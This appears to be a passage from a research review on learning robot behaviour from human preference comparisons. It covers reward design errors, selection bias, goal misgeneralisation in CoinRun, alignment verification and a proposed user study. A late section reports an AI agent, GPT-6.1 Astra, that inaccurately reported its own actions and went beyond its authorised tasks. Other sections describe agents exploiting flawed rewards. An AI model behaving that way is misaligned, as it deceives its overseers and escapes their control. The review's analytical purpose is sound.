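Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away from it. Both clips score −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. If the model uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts that 98% of people will choose A.

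To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. The total-reward model therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 54%, and the regret model 57%.

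Regret is the better description, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The researchers also taught participants the reward function in dollars before asking for their preferences. The study therefore shows how people apply a goal they were given, but it can't show whether a reward function captures a goal of their own.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few preference labels. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to it. Preference inversion uses 10 to 100 comparisons, so a wrong assumption about people could matter at that scale.

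Knox and colleagues also prove that comparing clips by their total reward can leave out essential information, even with unlimited labels. A robot that loses one point per step should reach the goal as quickly as possible, while one that gains one point per step should avoid the goal for as long as possible. But switching from one reward to the other changes the totals of any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the standard model predicts the same preferences under either reward.

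Gambles cause a similar problem. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. A judge who correctly ranks the outcomes by total alone will put the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the risk is worth taking only for 11. Ranking prompts by a single run each has the same weakness, because a worse prompt can win with a lucky run.

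If people judge by regret and an algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, the number it fits to each step measures how good the action was compared with the best alternative. The algorithm then wrongly uses that number as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake.

### What people notice that a script misses

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared human and scripted labels. They watched pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair, and a script labelled the same pairs by total reward. In one pair, an ant-like robot had got closer to its goal but was lying on its back. The script labelled that clip as better, but the person chose the other. In another pair, the script's label didn't account for a two-legged robot falling over. They found that the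 human and scripted labels often differed on all their tasks.

They then used each set of labels to train three kinds of reward model. The simplest scores each step separately. A recurrent model also takes earlier steps into account, and their own Preference Transformer learns in addition how much weight each step deserves. An agent trained on each learned reward, and the researchers scored it by the benchmark's own measure:

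| Tasks | Trained on the true reward | Simple model, script / people | Recurrent model, script / people | Preference Transformer, script / people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 26.3 / 20.2 | 39.0 / 24.3 | 50.0 / 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 79.6 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 71.0 | 80.1 / 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 / 72.8 | 73.4 / 68.7 | 77.6 / 74.7 |

The two older models did worse with human labels in every group of tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted labels can be misleading. In the second row, the recurrent model comes first with scripted labels and the Preference Transformer comes first with human ones, but this reversal depends on one of the row's four datasets, where scores varied by about 30 points or more between runs. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer leads with both kinds of labels.

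Scripted labels can also give worse results than human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one combination of the Preference Transformer with another training algorithm did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. So we can't estimate how a method would do with human labels by subtracting a fixed amount from its result with scripted ones.

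The table is also circular, because it scores every agent by the benchmark's reward, including those that learned from people. If a person marks down a fast but unsteady run, an agent that learns this may run more slowly and lose points for doing what the person asked. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the agents' behaviour themselves, without knowing which model had trained each agent, and they preferred the agents trained with their own model. But they had also supplied the labels, so this shows only that the agents matched the researchers' judgement.

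Even these human labels followed written instructions. For the two-legged robot, the judge had to mark down abnormal movement such as walking on one leg. Christiano and colleagues had asked for that kind of movement when they trained a cheetah to run on one leg. A judge could therefore prefer or reject the same clip depending on the instructions, so a human label may reflect the researchers' wishes more than the judge's.

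More recent work has mostly kept scripted labels or replaced them with other proxies. The Preference Transformer came last in Ng and colleagues' 2025 scripted tests, probably because it had to learn from scratch from at most 100 labels. *Align-Pro* and *PrefPO* use language models as judges. These models might detect a fall that a reward function ignores, but their judgments may not match the user's preferences.

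### The reward itself may be wrong

Scripted labels reproduce any errors in the reward function used to generate them, and such errors are common. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error to write their most recent reward function.

The researchers then asked 30 experts to choose rewards for an agent on a four-by-four grid. The agent has to spend as many of 200 steps as possible well fed. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to drink at the water. The experts set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the agent could earn the most reward by doing something substantially different from what the expert intended.

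Booth and colleagues found that experts tend to rate how good each moment is, while the algorithm adds up the ratings. Suppose an expert gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each rating looks sensible, but an agent can score higher by never eating. If the food is six moves from the water, an agent that stays at the water collects over 0.7 per step, while one that travels back and forth to eat collects about 0.6, by a rough calculation.

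They also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward function to the algorithm or settings they were using, so it worked less well with others. A comparison between two training methods can then favour the one the reward's designer used.

The study shows that even experts can get a reward wrong in a world of 16 squares, and a household robot has far more ways to go wrong. The 53% figure is not an estimate of the error rate for the running tasks in the prompt-tuning experiments, because their rewards are simpler and better tested.

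### How choosing the best score exaggerates it

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose error raised its score. If each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is error.

The best of 15 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The error makes the scores $\sqrt2$ times as spread out as the true quality. In standard deviations of true quality, the winner therefore scores on average $1.74\times\sqrt2\approx2.45$ above the mean, but its true quality is on average only 1.23 above.

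Success rates from a few runs can be just as misleading. If 15 prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten runs, the best-scoring one will succeed in about 77% of its runs on average. A researcher who reports the same runs used to select the prompt would claim a 27-point improvement that doesn't exist.

Scoring the winner again on fresh test episodes fixes this. The new random errors average zero, so the winner's expected score drops from 2.45 to its true quality of 1.23. Choosing it was still worthwhile, but the reported score was too high.

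Repeated tests can't fix a flaw that recurs in every episode. Suppose the reward gives full credit when the robot slides forward on its back. A prompt that makes the robot slide will then score well in every test. In the example, the fresh score would be 2.45 again, and the researcher would take this as confirmation.

ZO-RankSGD has the same weakness, even though it never simply adopts the winner. Random errors push the prompt in a different direction each round, so they largely cancel out over many rounds. A systematic flaw pushes it in a similar direction every time, just as a real improvement would, so the flaw's effect grows with more rounds.

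### Does a frozen agent need a penalty for drifting?

Methods that change an agent's weights often penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour, because a strong search can exploit flaws in the learned preference. Ng and colleagues argue that their frozen planner needs no such constraint.

Preference inversion stayed stable over long training, which gives this some support. Another method, which also left the planner's weights unchanged and steered its output with a learned reward model, was stable too. This comes close to testing over-optimisation, since the planners trained on a small set of labels and the researchers scored them by the true return. But the labels came from that same return, so the test couldn't reveal a difference between the return and what a person wants. Preference inversion also learns by reconstructing preferred trajectories, which leaves less to exploit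 than maximising a score would.

Freezing the weights alone doesn't keep behaviour close to the original. A soft prompt tuned on random movement made Zheng and colleagues' frozen network do far worse than an agent with no prompt, and just renaming a stove made Watts and Cui's frozen robot policy fail almost every time. An agent trained on many recordings, good and bad, can produce many behaviours that nobody wants, and a prompt can bring them out.

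A small search limits the danger, because picking the best of $n$ random candidates can make any particular kind of outcome at most $n$ times as likely. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the robot exploit a flaw in the reward and so get the top score. With 15 candidates, the chance that the search finds such a prompt is 1.5%. With 3,000, the most that Hu and colleagues' settings allow for one run, it is 95%. The real odds would differ because their search doesn't draw its candidates independently, but having few adjustable values offers little protection if the search tries enough candidates.

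Other researchers have kept a constraint even though the main model is frozen. Preference Goal Tuning applies it to the agent's behaviour, and *Align-Pro* applies it to the model that rewrites the prompts. Swapping one word for a near-synonym can ruin a robot's performance, so limiting changes to the prompt may not limit changes in behaviour. Measuring the change in the agent's actions is safer.

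None of the prompt-tuning studies described so far tracked both a proxy and independent human judgements during the search, so it is unknown how soon a prompt search starts to exploit its proxy.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if all these problems were solved, making an agent do exactly what its user prefers would be the wrong goal. A preference shows which option someone would choose but not why. Two people may pick the same stride, one because it looks natural and the other because a faster one hurts, and they would want different things as soon as the situation changed.

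People may also hold values that they can't weigh against each other on the single scale that a reward function requires. A theory of consistent choice doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable, since someone may consistently prefer a delivery robot that forces pedestrians off the pavement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

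One reply is that standards also have to come from people's judgements, and comparisons are a practical way to collect those judgements. Kim and colleagues, for example, instructed judges to choose the clip that better met a written description of good walking, whatever their own taste. Comparisons can therefore express a standard as well as a preference, provided judges are asked to apply one.

Another reply is that preferences are a good target for harmless matters of taste. If a user wants a simulated robot to hop gently, as in Ng and colleagues' three-user study, that preference is the only standard the robot has to meet.

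Both replies are right, but neither helps the pedestrian, who never compares any clips, and neither helps much with harm that takes years to appear. For the artificial knee, it would make sense for doctors and wearers to agree first on which strides are safe, and for each wearer then to compare only those. A wearer's choices can show which safe stride is most comfortable, but they are poor evidence of how a stride will affect the hip.

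## What evidence would justify calling the adapted behaviour aligned?

If a company called its artificial knee "aligned", one reader might take this to mean that the wearer likes the stride, and another that the knee won't buckle on a staircase.

The table lists five claims that someone might make about an adapted walking robot, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
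|---|---|
| The user prefers the tuned agent to the untuned one | Blind comparisons of fresh runs |
| The prompt captures this user's preference and not just general competence | The user also prefers their own prompt to prompts tuned for other people |
| The behaviour holds in new conditions | The same comparisons on slopes, with loads and some weeks later |
| The agent avoids harms that nobody ranked | Many runs checked against a list of violations, plus a search for conditions that cause them |
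| The agent pursues what the user wants, not something that coincided with it in tuning | Tests in which the two call for different actions |

If tuning has made the robot stumble less, almost every user will prefer it to the untuned one, whatever gait they asked for. Exchanging prompts between users separates this general improvement from a personal one. Suppose Anna prefers the agent with her own prompt to the untuned agent in 80% of comparisons. If she prefers the agent with Ben's prompt to the untuned agent in 78%, his prompt helps her nearly as much as her own. If that figure is only 45%, Anna's prompt contains something specific to her.

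Each claim about an agent needs its own test, because a harder claim can be true while an easier one is false. For example, a robot that stands still harms nobody but won't satisfy its user.

### Testing an agent with a handful of questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a kind of driving test for robots: a short set of questions that aligned robots pass and misaligned ones fail. They take the human's reward function $R$ as the standard. A robot with policy $\pi$ is aligned to within $\epsilon$ if

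$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

As in the formula for regret, $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward available from state $s$. $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward this robot can expect to collect from there. If $\epsilon=0$, the robot is exactly aligned. The definition is strict because it covers every state, not just the average one.

The strongest results depend on three assumptions. The human's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance covered or time spent in water. The robot also has a reward function built from the same features. The robot is rational, meaning it always chooses the best action according to its own reward. Only the robot's weights are then unknown, and every answer it gives narrows them down.

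Suppose the features are metres walked and stumbles, with weights $w_m$ and $w_s$. The robot can walk or stay put, and if it walks, it can take smooth or rough ground. In the same time, rough ground gains it 4 metres and costs it one stumble. The human wants it to walk on the smooth ground. Two questions settle whether it will:

- Would it rather walk 5 metres without stumbling or stay where it is? If it would rather walk, then $w_m>0$.
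- Would it rather walk 10 metres with one stumble or 6 metres with none? If it chooses the 6 metres, then $6w_m>10w_m+w_s$, so $w_s<-4w_m$.

A rational robot that gives both answers will walk, and will take the smooth ground wherever this choice comes up. A third question, about choosing between 8 metres with one stumble and 6 metres with none, would be redundant because the expected answer implies $w_s<-2w_m$, which already follows from the first two answers.

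A small test can cover a large environment for the same reason. Every state where the robot has to choose adds an inequality, but most of these inequalities follow from a few others, and Brown and colleagues use a standard optimisation method to remove the redundant ones. In one of their examples, a robot on an island grid has to reach a goal without entering the water. Two comparisons are enough to test it. One checks that the robot prefers finishing to walking further, and the other checks that it prefers walking on land to walking through water.

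Most people can't write down their reward function, so a program has to learn it from their preferences before choosing the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests judged agents with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

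They also prove that two queries can check a rational robot across infinitely many environments with the same reward function. This is less practical than it sounds because the tester has to design both test environments, and each query returns everything the robot would do in one of them.

The guarantee no longer holds when the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in a world with few states. A robot that chooses correctly 99% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there. Brown and colleagues propose several ways to pick revealing states. A misaligned robot can still pass these tests, although one of the methods was nearly always right in their grid worlds.

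Someone testing a prompt-tuned agent usually can't assume that it is rational with respect to any reward function, because a Decision Transformer is trained only to continue recordings. The tester could check which of two trajectories the network assigns a higher probability, but a movement that is common in the recordings would get a high probability whether or not the user likes it. Without the assumption of rationality, a right choice in one state also doesn't guarantee a right choice in the next.

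### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent that behaves perfectly during tuning may still be pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to reach the coin reliably.

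Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user sets the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on the same kind of level couldn't distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

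A success rate can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A crude program that made random rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 points is too large to be luck over so many levels, but it probably exists because the trained agent was better at avoiding obstacles and not getting stuck, rather than because it partly understood the task. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

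Looking inside the network might not have revealed the agent's goal either. Besides choosing actions, Langosco and colleagues' network estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been in training. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. It would have stopped in front of the wall if it had been aiming for the place where the estimate was highest.

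It is also hard to predict which proxy for the intended goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents trained on similar mazes tended to follow shape over colour.

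Brown and Young trained 298 agents in one or two stages and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In an analysis of 108 agents, scores fitted to some pairs predicted the favourite in about 90% of the others, so the agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. What an agent learned to pursue in the first stage still influenced it after a second stage with a different target. The study used simple mazes and only one training run per agent, so the result may not carry over to robots. But if old goals can persist after an agent's weights change, there is little reason to expect a new prompt to erase them.

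Varying the training levels can reduce misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues found that it fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find them anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of training levels that separate the true goal from its stand-in. Ordinary training needed about 1% of such levels in one maze task and about 10% in two others.

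Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the true goal does badly in the levels that expose this, so these methods train it on more of them. They usually prevented misgeneralisation even when such levels made up a much smaller share of the levels, though not always. They also need a reward that stays correct in unusual levels, which a user's preferences may not supply.

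### What the coin means for a prompt

Suppose a user wants a robot that lands gently, and the gentle robots in the recordings are also slow. The user's choices then fit "gentle" and "slow" equally well, and the tuned prompt may produce either behaviour. Another 60 comparisons from the same recordings wouldn't distinguish the two, but a single comparison between a fast robot that lands softly and a slow one that lands heavily might.

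Armstrong and colleagues built a similar question into their agent. It produced two candidate reward functions, showed a person a picture of what each would reward, and asked which one was meant. After further training on the chosen reward in the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of them. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so the figure needs independent confirmation. The idea is still useful for prompt tuning, because one well-chosen question may reveal more than a long series of random ones.

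Such tests can only rule out stand-ins that somebody has thought of. A robot that passes the gentle-and-fast test may still be following the angle of its body or the sound of its feet. Behaviour alone therefore cannot prove the strongest of the five claims. Researchers can list the likely stand-ins, build a test for each, and report which tests the agent has passed.

Researchers also need to say beforehand what counts as failure. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as goal-directed behaviour that earns a low reward, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they don't formally define "low". Without a threshold, a researcher can see a disappointing reward and decide that it was high enough.

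### A capable agent that exceeded its authority

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a language-model agent, shows why harms need to be tested for separately. The agent, intended for ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex, was designed to do more complex tasks with less human help. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the agent did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

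Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A user who compared only the finished work would probably have preferred the more persistent agent, because the result may not show an unauthorised step taken along the way.

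OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. None of these reports specifies how often the agent overstepped, so outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was. The agent is very different from a frozen robot policy with a tuned prompt, but the same conflict could arise with a walking robot. If users reward it for reaching its destination, tuning may favour a gait that keeps going when it should stop. A tester could mark off part of the floor, put the destination behind the line, and count how often the robot crosses it.

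### A study with twelve users

In Ng and colleagues' work, three users judged planners adapted to their own taste, which showed that such a study is feasible. A larger version could test all five claims on a simulated two-legged robot.

Twelve people write down how they want the robot to walk. The agent's pretraining recordings should include gaits close to what they describe. Otherwise, a failure could mean that the frozen agent could not produce such a gait. Each person then compares 100 pairs of recorded runs. Without using the environment's reward, the program tunes a prompt on 80 of these comparisons and uses the other 20 to decide when to stop.

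The researchers then compare each user's tuned prompt with five alternatives:

| Alternative | What a win for the tuned prompt would show |
|---|---|
| The untuned agent with its usual prompt | The user prefers the new behaviour |
| A random prompt from the demonstrations | The gain doesn't come from just any change of prompt |
| The best demonstration the user can find by hand | Tuning adds something to simply choosing an example |
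| Full fine-tuning on the same comparisons | Changing the weights would not have served the user better |
| Prompts tuned for the other eleven users | The prompt fits this user in particular |

The hand-picked demonstration is an important control because, in the bandit experiments, choosing a good segment worked better than altering one. If a user can find an equally good prompt in ten minutes of browsing, the search isn't worth running. The fully fine-tuned agent should get the same 80 comparisons for training and 20 for deciding when to stop, plus a reasonable step size, or it will be too easy to beat.

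Users shouldn't know which agent they are watching, so the program shows new runs side by side, unlabelled and in random order. A user may prefer one clip only because the other is worse, so a second group of raters sees each clip on its own. These raters read the user's written description and say whether the robot's behaviour matches it, again without knowing which method produced the clip.

For the exchange of prompts, each user watches runs from all twelve tuned prompts and picks a favourite. If the prompts contained nothing personal, we would expect one user in twelve to pick their own, and the chance that four or more do so would be about 1.4%. A prompt that everyone likes can't produce a false success, because if all twelve users choose it, only one is choosing their own. Users with similar tastes may pick each other's prompts, so the test is more likely to miss a personal effect than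 to show one that doesn't exist.

The researchers then repeat the comparisons on a slope, on a slippery floor and with a heavier body. They add scenes that separate each user's wish from its likely proxies, such as a downhill stretch where a robot can move fast and still land gently. In every run, software counts falls, overextended joints, collisions and steps into a forbidden area. The list of violations should be written before tuning starts, with help from people who might stand near such a robot.

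Four weeks later, the users make fresh comparisons and see 20 of the original pairs again, to show whether they still like the gait and how consistent their choices are. Suppose they make the same choice as before in 80% of the repeated pairs. If each choice departs at random from a stable preference, they express that preference about 89% of the time. A perfect model of the user could predict only that share of their choices, so a method that reaches 85% would be doing very well.

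### How much the numbers can show

The table gives the true rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming independent observations. For results with no exceptions, the table gives a one-sided limit.

| Result | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|
| The tuned agent wins 60 of 100 comparisons | About 50% to 69% |
| It wins 600 of 1,000 | About 57% to 63% |
| All 12 users prefer it | At least 78% of similar users |
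| No violation in 50 episodes | Up to about 6% |
| No violation in 300 episodes | Up to about 1% |
| No violation in 3,000 episodes | Up to about 0.1% |

Winning 60 of 100 comparisons is barely distinguishable from a draw. If the true win rate is 60%, a study with 100 comparisons will detect the preference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 200 comparisons, or nearly 800 if the true win rate is 55%.

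To learn about users in general, it is better to recruit more of them than to collect more comparisons from each. Suppose ten users each make 100 comparisons, and their true rates of preferring the adapted behaviour vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 11 points. If all 1,000 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points, but because they come from only ten people, it is nearer 9.

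The limits on violations come from a short calculation. If each episode has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Fifty episodes without a violation offer little reassurance, because the true violation rate could plausibly still be 6%, which is far too high for a robot that shares a room with people. If the true rate were 2%, 50 episodes would show no violation 36% of the time, and 300 episodes only 0.2% of the time.

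Each prompt also needs its own episode count. Running 25 episodes for each of twelve prompts gives 300 in total, but that total mainly limits the average violation rate across prompts. A prompt with no violations in 25 episodes could still cause one in up to 11% of runs. Running 300 episodes per prompt takes little time in a simulator, but would take ten hours per prompt on a real robot at two minutes per episode.

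These limits apply only to the kinds of conditions in the test. Three hundred runs without a violation on a dry floor don't show how the agent will behave on a wet one. Researchers should therefore also search for conditions that cause violations, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for levels that expose a wrong goal. A violation found this way shows where the agent fails, but not how often.

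The study also compares five alternatives in four kinds of surroundings, and with 20 comparisons, some differences could appear by chance. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 64%. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison before they begin. The obvious choice is the tuned prompt against the hand-picked demonstration on level ground.

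### Is this too much to ask of a gentle hop?

One objection to requiring more evidence is that the user's own satisfaction is enough for low-stakes personalisation. Someone who wants a simulated character to hop gently can watch it for a minute and delete the prompt if they don't like it, without a panel of raters or a retest after four weeks. Deleting the prompt completely restores the original agent because the weights have not changed. Requiring 300 clean episodes per user would make personal prompts too expensive to offer, leaving users with a default gait that nobody chose for them.

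A user's blind comparisons are enough evidence to claim that the user is satisfied. A developer can collect 100 of them in under ten minutes and report that this person preferred the tuned gait on level ground, without testing how the agent handles slopes or forbidden areas. The developer needs those more demanding tests to claim that the gait will suit the user in other places, that it is safe, or that the agent is aligned without further qualification.

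The same prompt can also be used where the stakes are higher. A gait tuned for an on-screen character may later be used on a 60-kilogram machine in a shared kitchen, where a fall can hurt someone before the user has time to delete the prompt. The ten minutes of comparisons show only which gait the user liked on the screen. To call the machine safe, someone would also have to count its falls and collisions in that kitchen, with the load it will carry.
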